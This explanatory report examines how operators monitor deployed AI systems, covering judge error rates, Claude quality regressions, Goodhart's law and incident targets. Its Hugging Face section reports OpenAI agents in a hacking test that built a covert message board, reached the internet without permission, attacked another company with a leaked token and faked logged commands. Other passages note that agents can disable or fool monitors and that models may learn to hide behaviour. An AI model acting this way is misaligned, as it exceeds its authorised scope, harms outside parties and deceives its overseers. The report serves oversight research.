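*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers, using a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two criticisms made the same point. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. It called about 20% of the pairs from two AI reviewers similar, and correcting for these error rates leaves that figure almost unchanged. For pairs that included a human, the raw rate was only around 5% to 8%. The same correction reduces 5% to about 2%, so even a fairly accurate judge can more than double the apparent rate of something uncommon.

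Judges do worse on questions of preference. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought each chatbot's estimated win rate close to the human figure, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

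The error in an overall rate can also look small because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether the products and films that chatbots recommended existed in a catalogue. Its 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. The researchers tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on recommendations from MovieLens, a film catalogue, where the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero, so they kept the raw rates.

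Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that their own company built to take food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They ran generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages through the agent and compared the automated quality check with a human reading of the transcripts. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged nothing.

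The judge had often described the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the step where the agent must get confirmation before placing an order. But the judge could score only whether the agent understood the request, personalised its answers and matched the brand's voice, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the final check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The dashboard would have shown a failure rate of 0%, even though the judge had noted a suspected bug in about 57% of the conversations.

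No formula can correct a flag rate of zero, because the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen correction is then zero or negative, whatever the true prevalence. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if such a check flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. This range is only an illustration, because they measured sensitivity on recurring problems, not single conversations, and had to assume the specificity. Their test conversations also included an unusual number of the long, complicated orders that the check handles worst, so it would probably catch more on ordinary traffic.

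Human labels have errors too. When two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. A judge measured against the second reader alone would get no credit for catching defects in the seven conversations that only the first reader flagged. In the catalogue study, the labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which may have nudged people towards agreeing with it.

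### Why error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the behaviour becomes more or less common, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but these often change in a live product.

*New topics* can change a monitor's error rates overnight. Suppose a storm cancels thousands of flights and the airline temporarily offers refunds to everyone. The assistant explains the offer correctly, but the monitor compares its answers with the usual policy and flags many of them. If specificity falls from 99% to 98.5%, flags rise by 46% even though the assistant invents no more refunds than before.

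A new model can make different mistakes, which the monitor may be better or worse at catching. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge, Mistral Large, often accepted Gemma's wrong answers and rejected its right ones. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead three times too large.

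These were exam questions, not customers' conversations, and Fiedler found less extreme errors in mathematics. But a company that replaces the model behind its assistant and keeps using the old error rates is assuming they still apply, and that assumption failed here. It would need to label new conversations after each major change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops run by the US standards agency NIST said they struggled to adapt their monitoring to vendors' rapid releases. One said that uncertainty in monitoring was "in fact, ignored".

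*An updated monitor* means that earlier and later flag rates can't be compared directly, even if the assistant stays the same. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's new model needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get a very different number of alerts. When the hospitals in the 2026 sepsis study switched their alerts to the new model, they kept calculating the old model's scores in the background. An AI company can similarly run both monitors on the same conversations for a few weeks to see how much of any jump in flags comes from the new monitor.

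*Shared blind spots* are a concern when a company uses similar models to run a product and to monitor it. If the assistant misapplies a refund rule, a judge built on the same model may misapply it too. The comparison of scientific reviews gives this concern some support, since AI reviewers' comments matched each other's much more often than they matched humans'. But models that notice the same things may still miss different things, and more direct tests have had mixed results. In the catalogue study, the judge's net error was almost identical for recommendations from its own maker's model and from others. Fiedler found that a newer Gemma judge was worse at grading Gemma 3 than at grading Qwen in biology, but so was Mistral's judge, so the Gemma judge's similarity to Gemma 3 probably isn't the main reason.

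### What a steady flag rate is good for

Flag counts, like incident counts, can still reveal a change if their bias stays steady. Some evidence for this comes from epidemiology. Siems and Münnich (2026), in *From case counts to probability sampling*, simulated a year-long epidemic in two German districts. Even when they applied the wrong figures for test accuracy, the shape of the epidemic could remain recognisable. But false positives dominated when infections were rare, and the 95% intervals for changes in the uncorrected positive rate contained the true change only 73% of the time.

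The airline's monitor can detect large changes. If invented refunds rise from 0.1% to 1% of conversations, flags rise by 66%, from 107,900 to 179,000. With 10 million conversations, chance would normally move the total by well under 1%, so the increase is too large to be noise. A fall in specificity from 99% to 98.3% would produce roughly the same increase, but staff could tell which had happened within an afternoon by reading 100 of the flags raised after the increase. About 45 would involve an invented refund if invented refunds had become more common, compared with only four or five if the monitor had become less specific.

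Small changes are much harder to interpret. Halving the number of invented refunds removes 3,950 flags, also far more than chance would explain. But a rise in specificity from 99% to 99.04% would remove about as many, and a slight change in what customers talk about could easily cause that rise. A flag rate can therefore warn of sudden, large increases in the behaviours a monitor detects, as long as somebody reads a sample of the flags when the rate jumps. It can't warn of failures that the monitor can't detect. The coffee brand's ordering agent could have mishandled twice as many carts, and its recorded failure rate would still have been zero.

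## Can operators have full logs and normal dashboards and still miss a failure?

Yes, an operator can record every request and still miss a failure for weeks, because somebody has to notice the relevant records, understand them and foresee what could happen next. In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed a decline in the quality of Anthropic's model Claude weeks before the company found the cause. OpenAI's staff investigated two alerts about misbehaving AI agents in the weeks before such agents broke into Hugging Face, and both times they let testing continue or resume. Better-chosen counts could have helped Anthropic, but OpenAI already had warnings, and the information was split among different people.

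### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

*Operator awareness* is what the people running a system know about its current state and where it is heading. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call it situation awareness. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant signals, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next.

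Suppose the airline's dashboard shows that the share of conversations ending without a human agent has risen from 70% to 75%. A manager who sees the figure has reached Endsley's first level. She reaches the second if she finds out that customers are leaving satisfied because the assistant has started promising refunds that the airline doesn't offer. She reaches the third if she foresees the complaints that will follow when the airline refuses to pay.

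A dashboard mainly helps with the first level, and only for the signals its designers chose. The manager in this example could look at an accurate number every morning and take it as good news.

### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), staff could not at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs:

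| Bug | Introduced | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | From 4 September | Some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long inputs and got worse answers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word |

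At first, the routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which sent more of them to the wrong servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of requests. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic gives no traffic shares for the other two bugs.

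Averaging helps explain why evaluations could miss a problem like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude answers 95% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 75% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls from 95% to 94.84%. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, too large to distinguish that fall from chance variation. To detect it reliably, Anthropic would need about 300,000 questions before the bug appeared and as many after. An evaluation of any size would miss the bug if it bypassed the faulty routing.

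The same bug looks much larger when counted by user. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. That figure includes the days at the end of August when misrouting was worse. But even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, assuming each message's chance was independent.

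Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so the routing errors weren't independent. Some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports could conflict even when both were accurate.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting partly because Claude can recover from its mistakes. A programming test typically checks whether the finished code works, so Claude still passes if it makes an error, sees the program crash and repairs it.

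Suppose a task has 20 steps and Claude repairs 95% of its errors. If its error rate per step rises from 1% to 3%, the number of errors triples, but the share of tasks it completes correctly falls only from 99% to 97%. A user who has to wait for the repairs notices the change more easily than someone reading the evaluation results.

*Overlapping faults* made the complaints look random. Each bug produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so no single explanation fitted all the reports. Even a correct repair could have seemed useless. Suppose 100 complaints arrive each week and one bug causes 15 of them. Fixing it would reduce the total to about 85, but a drop of that size could easily happen by chance.

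Staff saw complaints jump on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. The compiler fault was even harder to diagnose, because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Finally, privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that contained the evidence. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can see what users write, especially if the user hasn't submitted the conversation as feedback. These limits are good for users, but they make a complete log less useful for diagnosis, because engineers need to compare reported conversations with ordinary ones to learn how they differ.

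Reports with specific examples, and patterns across different uses, eventually helped the engineers separate the three bugs. User complaints about Claude Opus 3, an older model, led them to reverse a change they had already reversed for another model. Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters and promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

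### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar problem in a different part of its product. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect the service that other companies use to build on Claude, so an accurate dashboard for that service could have shown nothing wrong.

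On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Users soon said the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

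An update on 26 March was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, so users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

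On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers under about 100 words unless a task needed more, and to keep comments between actions even shorter. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, much as favourable tests had preceded OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed instructions line by line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models Anthropic checked, which made the result less likely to be chance. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

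Anthropic does not say what share of traffic each change affected. It says each one affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent decline. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

Employees weren't always using the same product as customers. An unrelated internal experiment made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Finding the cause took more than a week.

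A bug that is rare across all sessions can still affect most of one person's work. Anthropic called sessions left idle for an hour a "corner case". But in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) said he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

People can also miss a decline in quality when nobody is watching each step. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who said that falling quality is obvious in conversation but doesn't show in automated work until several tasks later. Complaints are therefore likely to under-represent companies that run Claude Code unattended.

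Some users told Fortune (2026) that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. An evaluation that fails to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence against it if the evaluation runs different software, uses shorter sessions or checks only the finished result. Anthropic says users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible. It promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad evaluations for every change to Claude's standing instructions, and release risky changes more gradually.

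### A count that did move

One set of logs showed a change while the complaints still looked like noise. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by Claude Code between 30 January and 1 April. TechRadar reported that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, presented the findings publicly.

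The most useful measure was how many files Claude read for each edit it made. A careful programmer reads related code and tests before changing anything, so a fall in this ratio could reveal careless work before anyone knows whether the edit was wrong. Two other measures moved in the same direction:

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
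| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts avoid several of the problems that hid the faults from Anthropic. They measure steps in the work, so a careless edit still counts if Claude repairs it later. They have a denominator, and they track one group of demanding tasks separately instead of averaging them with other users' tasks. A company could also compute them without an employee reading a customer's code. The analysis suggests that Anthropic monitor such signals among heavy users as an early warning.

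The figures are much less reliable as an explanation. They come from one user's work, and Claude wrote the analysis. The user also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to running five or more across ten projects in early March. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last, so the kind of work may have changed along with the amount. Somebody who already suspects a decline can also search many measures and report only the ones that changed.

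The user wrote a script to catch Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility, and it triggered 173 times in 17 days after never triggering before 8 March. This figure is particularly weak evidence because the user had added each phrase the script looked for after seeing Claude use it. The earlier count may have been zero partly because nothing was checking for those phrases.

The ratio's main fall was from 5.2 reads per edit in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week. This was before the March expansion and before the first of the three changes Anthropic later named. Those changes therefore can't have caused the fall, although InfoQ says the reported symptoms closely match them.

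The analysis attributed the problem to a reduction in Claude's reasoning and noted that Anthropic had started hiding that reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding it affected only the display. He pointed instead to 9 February, when a new model began setting the length of its own reasoning. That date fits the decline better, but the user answered that the problem persisted with this feature off and effort set to maximum. The counts were therefore good reason to investigate in February, but they didn't establish what had changed.

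### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was different because OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts before it happened. The agents were taking a hacking test rather than serving customers, but the case provides an unusually detailed record of what an operator's staff saw and understood.

OpenAI reconstructed the sequence in a technical report published in August. The agents were supposed to work separately, but had turned an internal server that supplies software into a message board:

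| Date | Signal | What staff understood or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed examples of both |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the server failed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control, took the server offline and closed known weaknesses |
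| 7 July | None reported | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Responders investigated but saw no link to Hugging Face |
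| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

Staff had therefore noticed important signals by late May, more than six weeks before the breach. In June, responders understood that agents were communicating through the server. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. They repaired a compromised server, which was a reasonable response to the problem they had recognised. The repair happened to erase the message board, but agents created another the day after testing resumed.

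A count of security incidents would have made this harder to see. The incident OpenAI opened on 5 July would add one to the total, and closing the known weaknesses would make it look resolved. The count would leave out the late-May observation and the 27 June decision, which mattered because they showed the behaviour had happened before.

The evidence in the logs was far more direct than the alerts. In an excerpt published in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Anyone who read that sentence would have understood the problem, but they would first have had to find it in the logs.

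METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how hard that was. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Many of these records were millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

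METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to do most of the reading, at an estimated cost of $400,000. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis that often didn't highlight the most important findings. METR therefore also had trouble noticing what mattered, even though its investigators knew which attack they were looking for.

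The logs were also not quite complete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. In at least 7% of the records, agents had faked some of the commands shown, although every case METR found was small. METR thinks large-scale tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out.

METR did not examine OpenAI's alerts or how the company responded to them, so the account of who understood what comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response, but they are easier to recognise now that the outcome is known. To judge the on-call staff's decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

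### Alert fatigue, better dashboards and automated triage

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less carefully, or not at all, after too many false or repeated alarms. The load can be heavy, and with the updated sepsis model described earlier, sepsis soon followed at most 4% of individual high scores. Reading the airline monitor's 107,900 flags at one minute each would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. These figures measure the burden on staff, but not how many real cases staff would overlook because of it.

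Alert fatigue doesn't fit the published record of the Hugging Face breach very well, because responders investigated on 27 June and again on 5 July and found something real both times. On 27 June, they more likely misinterpreted what they found, since suspicious network activity during a test of hacking ability can look like a sign that the test is working. Fewer false alarms would not have helped them judge where expected behaviour ended.

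One proposed solution is a dashboard that breaks results down by group. A chart of answer quality by server type could have exposed Anthropic's routing bug, and one by idle time could have exposed its memory bug. But it is hard to know beforehand which breakdown to choose. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the user is writing code or whether the session has been idle, define 1,024 possible groups. If a company tests each group for a decline and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, it should expect about 51 false alarms when nothing has changed. Testing only the groups that a recent update could affect would produce fewer false alarms, but someone would have had to suspect the routine update on 29 August.

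There is better evidence that automated *triage* worked. In triage, software sorts signals so that people see the important ones first. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. SecurityBrief UK reports that language models sorted the company's security data, and that connecting the signals they picked out exposed the breach. AI agents then reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. According to METR, Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

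However, Hugging Face had an easier question to answer, because an outsider running commands on its servers was an intruder whatever the purpose, while OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something. One success also doesn't show how many attacks the triage system misses. In a report from June, METR (2026) found that monitoring systems at AI companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them.

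OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents described what they were doing. But OpenAI also used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour in old records, so detecting this incident is weak evidence that the system would detect the next one. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since the June alert came two weeks before the breach.

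A new rule about responding to alerts may matter more than the extra detection. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious flag is a false alarm. Under that rule, responders would probably have paused the test on 27 June without needing to predict an attack on another company, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

The rule will disrupt many harmless experiments if the monitor often raises false alarms. Suppose it raises ten serious flags a week, nine of them false, and staff can clear only six of the nine in time. They would then interrupt three harmless experiments for every real problem, and the researchers running those experiments would have a reason to press staff to dismiss flags faster.

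## What happens to a count once it becomes a target?

When people are rewarded or punished for a count, it becomes a worse guide to failures, because lowering the count is often easier than preventing failures. Targets can still bring real improvements, as waiting-time targets appear to have done in English hospitals. But a falling count alone doesn't show how much of the fall comes from fewer failures. A rising count can be a good sign if staff have become more willing to report.

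### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a similar wording in 1997. The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower claim about monetary policy in 1975, writing that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a government might notice that inflation follows growth in the money supply, then find that the pattern weakens when it sets targets for the money supply.

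Goodhart wrote only that such patterns *tend* to collapse, while the popular version implies that every target ruins its measure. A pattern can also collapse without anyone cheating.

In the 1970s, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more a statistic influences decisions about society, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was American police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some delayed recording complaints until they had solved them. In plea bargains, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed.

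Campbell's second claim means that a target can cause failures as well as hide them. If an airline pays its chatbot team a bonus for keeping refund errors low, the team could stop the chatbot from mentioning refunds. Recorded errors would fall, but customers would lose money they were owed.

### Four ways a target can mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its connection to the goal.

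*Regressional Goodhart* happens because every imperfect measure contains some noise, so anyone who picks the best score also picks good luck. Suppose the airline compares 20 chatbot vendors that all average 5 incidents a year. If incidents occur independently, the chance that a particular vendor has one or none is:

**e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5) ≈ 4%**

The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The airline might well sign a contract with that vendor because of its record, but it should expect 5 incidents the next year.

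If the vendors do differ, the best record is only partly due to luck. For example, if their true averages vary around 5 incidents a year with a standard deviation of 2, a vendor with one incident this year should expect about three next year. A longer record would reduce the role of luck, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that any inexact measure will have some of this effect.

Choosing the lowest count can also be worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal.

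Suppose 19 of the vendors average 5 failures a year and record them all, while the twentieth averages 40 and records one in 40. The twentieth vendor has about a 51% chance of having the lowest count outright. An airline that always chose the lowest count would pick the worst vendor at least half the time, compared with 5% if it chose at random.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a measure works in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose the airline tests several versions of its assistant and finds that those with fewer refund errors understand the policy better. It then searches hundreds of versions for the lowest error count and finds one with no errors, but that version might send every refund question to the phone line.

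*Causal Goodhart* occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to track. If failures lead to complaints, which lead to incident reports, the airline could cut its incident count by making the complaint form harder to find. It might do this unintentionally while redesigning its website. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training a chatbot against it will produce longer answers that are no better.

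*Adversarial Goodhart* involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. A vendor that will lose its contract if it has more than ten incidents has a reason to call the eleventh a "product query". Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the *cobra effect*, named after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred more to collect the reward. If the airline paid staff $50 for every incident they reported, some might split one failure into three reports or deliberately cause the assistant to make mistakes.

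The adversary could also be an AI system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, but expected that later models might. Training a model against its monitor can reduce flags without reducing the behaviour, because the model may learn to hide it. Developers such as OpenAI say they try to avoid directly training the written reasoning that their monitors read.

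### Lowering the count but not the failures

A manager who has to lower an incident count will often find it easiest to change the capture probability. Suppose the airline's assistant makes 1,000 refund errors a quarter and 120 of them reach the incident log. The manager could do any of the following:

| Change | Example | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition | Count only errors that cost a customer over $100 | Staff can concentrate on serious errors |
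| Reclassify incidents | Move errors that staff later corrected into a "service recovery" file | The customer lost nothing in the end |
| Discourage reporting | Require a long form and a meeting with a manager | Each report will contain more detail |
| Search less | Have reviewers read 500 conversations a week instead of 1,000 | Reviewers' time is expensive |

If each change halved the count, all four together would reduce it from 120 to about 8, while the assistant still made 1,000 errors. Because each change has a plausible justification, the manager might not think of this as cheating.

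Campbell cited studies of President Nixon's crackdown on crime, which found that its main effect was to corrupt the crime figures. Police recorded fewer crimes and moved others into less serious categories. He also noted that for many crimes, changes in the rate reflect police activity more than the number of crimes committed.

A loose definition can make a comparison unreliable even without deliberate gaming. For years, California's DMV required companies testing self-driving cars to report *disengagements* as well as collisions. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. Companies had to decide for themselves which takeovers safety had required, and they used different criteria.

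Suppose two companies test identical cars for a million miles each, and each company's test drivers take control 1,000 times. One company reports all 1,000 takeovers, a rate of one per 1,000 miles. The other reviews its recordings, decides that only 50 takeovers were necessary, and reports one per 20,000 miles. Its cars appear to be 20 times as good. A company could also improve its figure by driving on easier roads, or by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking control, which would make the tests more dangerous.

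In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would replace the disengagement reports with more specific ones, covering events such as system failures and immobilised cars. Deciding whether a car is immobilised takes less judgement than deciding whether a takeover was needed. But the new figures would not be comparable with the old ones, and companies would still have a reason to test the limits of the new definitions.

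### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 to 2005, the British government published annual star ratings for health service organisations in England. Each organisation got a single score based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of organisations with poor scores faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) described the system as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compared it to Soviet production planning.

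Some of the improvement was probably real. One of the best-known targets required emergency departments to discharge or admit patients within four hours. According to *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, the government first applied it to 90% of patients and raised this to 98% by 2005. Research reviewed in *New Zealand's emergency department target* found that waiting times improved dramatically in England but not in Scotland or Wales, where the target did not apply. In Australia, the effects of a similar target varied between states, depending on how much emphasis each state government gave it.

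The comparison with Scotland and Wales makes it unlikely that the improvement came from a Britain-wide trend. But it can't show whether waits became shorter or were only recorded as shorter, because only English managers had a strong reason to alter their records. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), also by Bevan and Hood, says that reported performance improved on key targets but that some organisations may have manipulated data to achieve this. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, call the gaming of England's emergency targets well documented.

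Bevan and Hood define gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point", or letting performance slip where no target applies. A voter gave Prime Minister Tony Blair an example during the 2005 election campaign. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices would not let anyone book further ahead. The practice met its target, but a patient who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to wait and call again.

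They also describe two gaming problems from Soviet factories that could easily affect incident targets. One, the *ratchet effect*, occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's result. An economist who studied Soviet managers wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". If the airline allows a vendor 20 incidents this year and will lower next year's limit to whatever the vendor achieves, a vendor that could get down to 5 has a reason to stop at 18.

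A *threshold effect* occurs when everyone faces the same limit. If the limit is 20 incidents, vendors above it try to improve, but those well below it can let their standards slip and still meet it. This problem is hard to solve together with the *ratchet effect*, in which vendors hold back improvements to avoid a stricter target later. Setting each vendor's target from its own record weakens the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, and a common limit does the opposite.

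When an organisation reports that it has met a target, Bevan and Hood see four possibilities. It may be doing well at everything. It may have neglected whatever the target didn't measure. It may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, as the family doctors did. Or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data. The controller can't tell these apart without knowing how many organisations are honest.

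A target can also change how many organisations report honestly. Bevan and Hood point to St George's, a London hospital trust that twice drew attention to its own poor transplant results and suspended the programme itself. If a trust like that gets a low rating while others conceal their failures and get high ones, its managers learn that honest reporting is penalised. A chatbot vendor that logs every failure will learn the same lesson if it loses contracts to one that logs few.

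Even so, a gamed target can do more good than no target. Ambulance services had a target of reaching life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* quotes an official estimate that meeting it could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 a year. If ambulance services made half of the improvement needed and falsified the rest, they would still save hundreds of lives, but the government would overestimate how many.

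### When more reports are a good sign

Suppose hospital A harms 1,000 patients by mistake and its staff report 5% of the cases, while hospital B harms 500 and its staff report 20%. Hospital A has 50 reports and hospital B has 100, so the hospital that harms fewer patients appears twice as dangerous. If a regulator criticises hospital B for its number of reports, the quickest way for the hospital to lower that number is for its staff to report fewer cases.

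English regulators have used reporting rates to judge hospitals. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether that made sense in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* They studied a national system that had collected almost 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals in a decade. Hospitals sent fewer than 67,000 reports in total between 2003 and 2005, but more than a million a year by 2013. The increase mostly reflects more hospitals and staff using the system, since nobody thinks English hospitals became many times more dangerous.

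The researchers ranked hospitals by their reporting rates in 2011 and compared the ranking with the results of a staff survey:

| What staff said | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| The hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| The hospital tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| They had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 |
| They had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 (not statistically significant) |
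| The hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

Hospitals that encouraged reporting had more reports, and those that punished staff had fewer. The reporting rate had no clear relationship with whether staff had seen incidents. If reports mainly tracked the number of incidents, that relationship should have been stronger.

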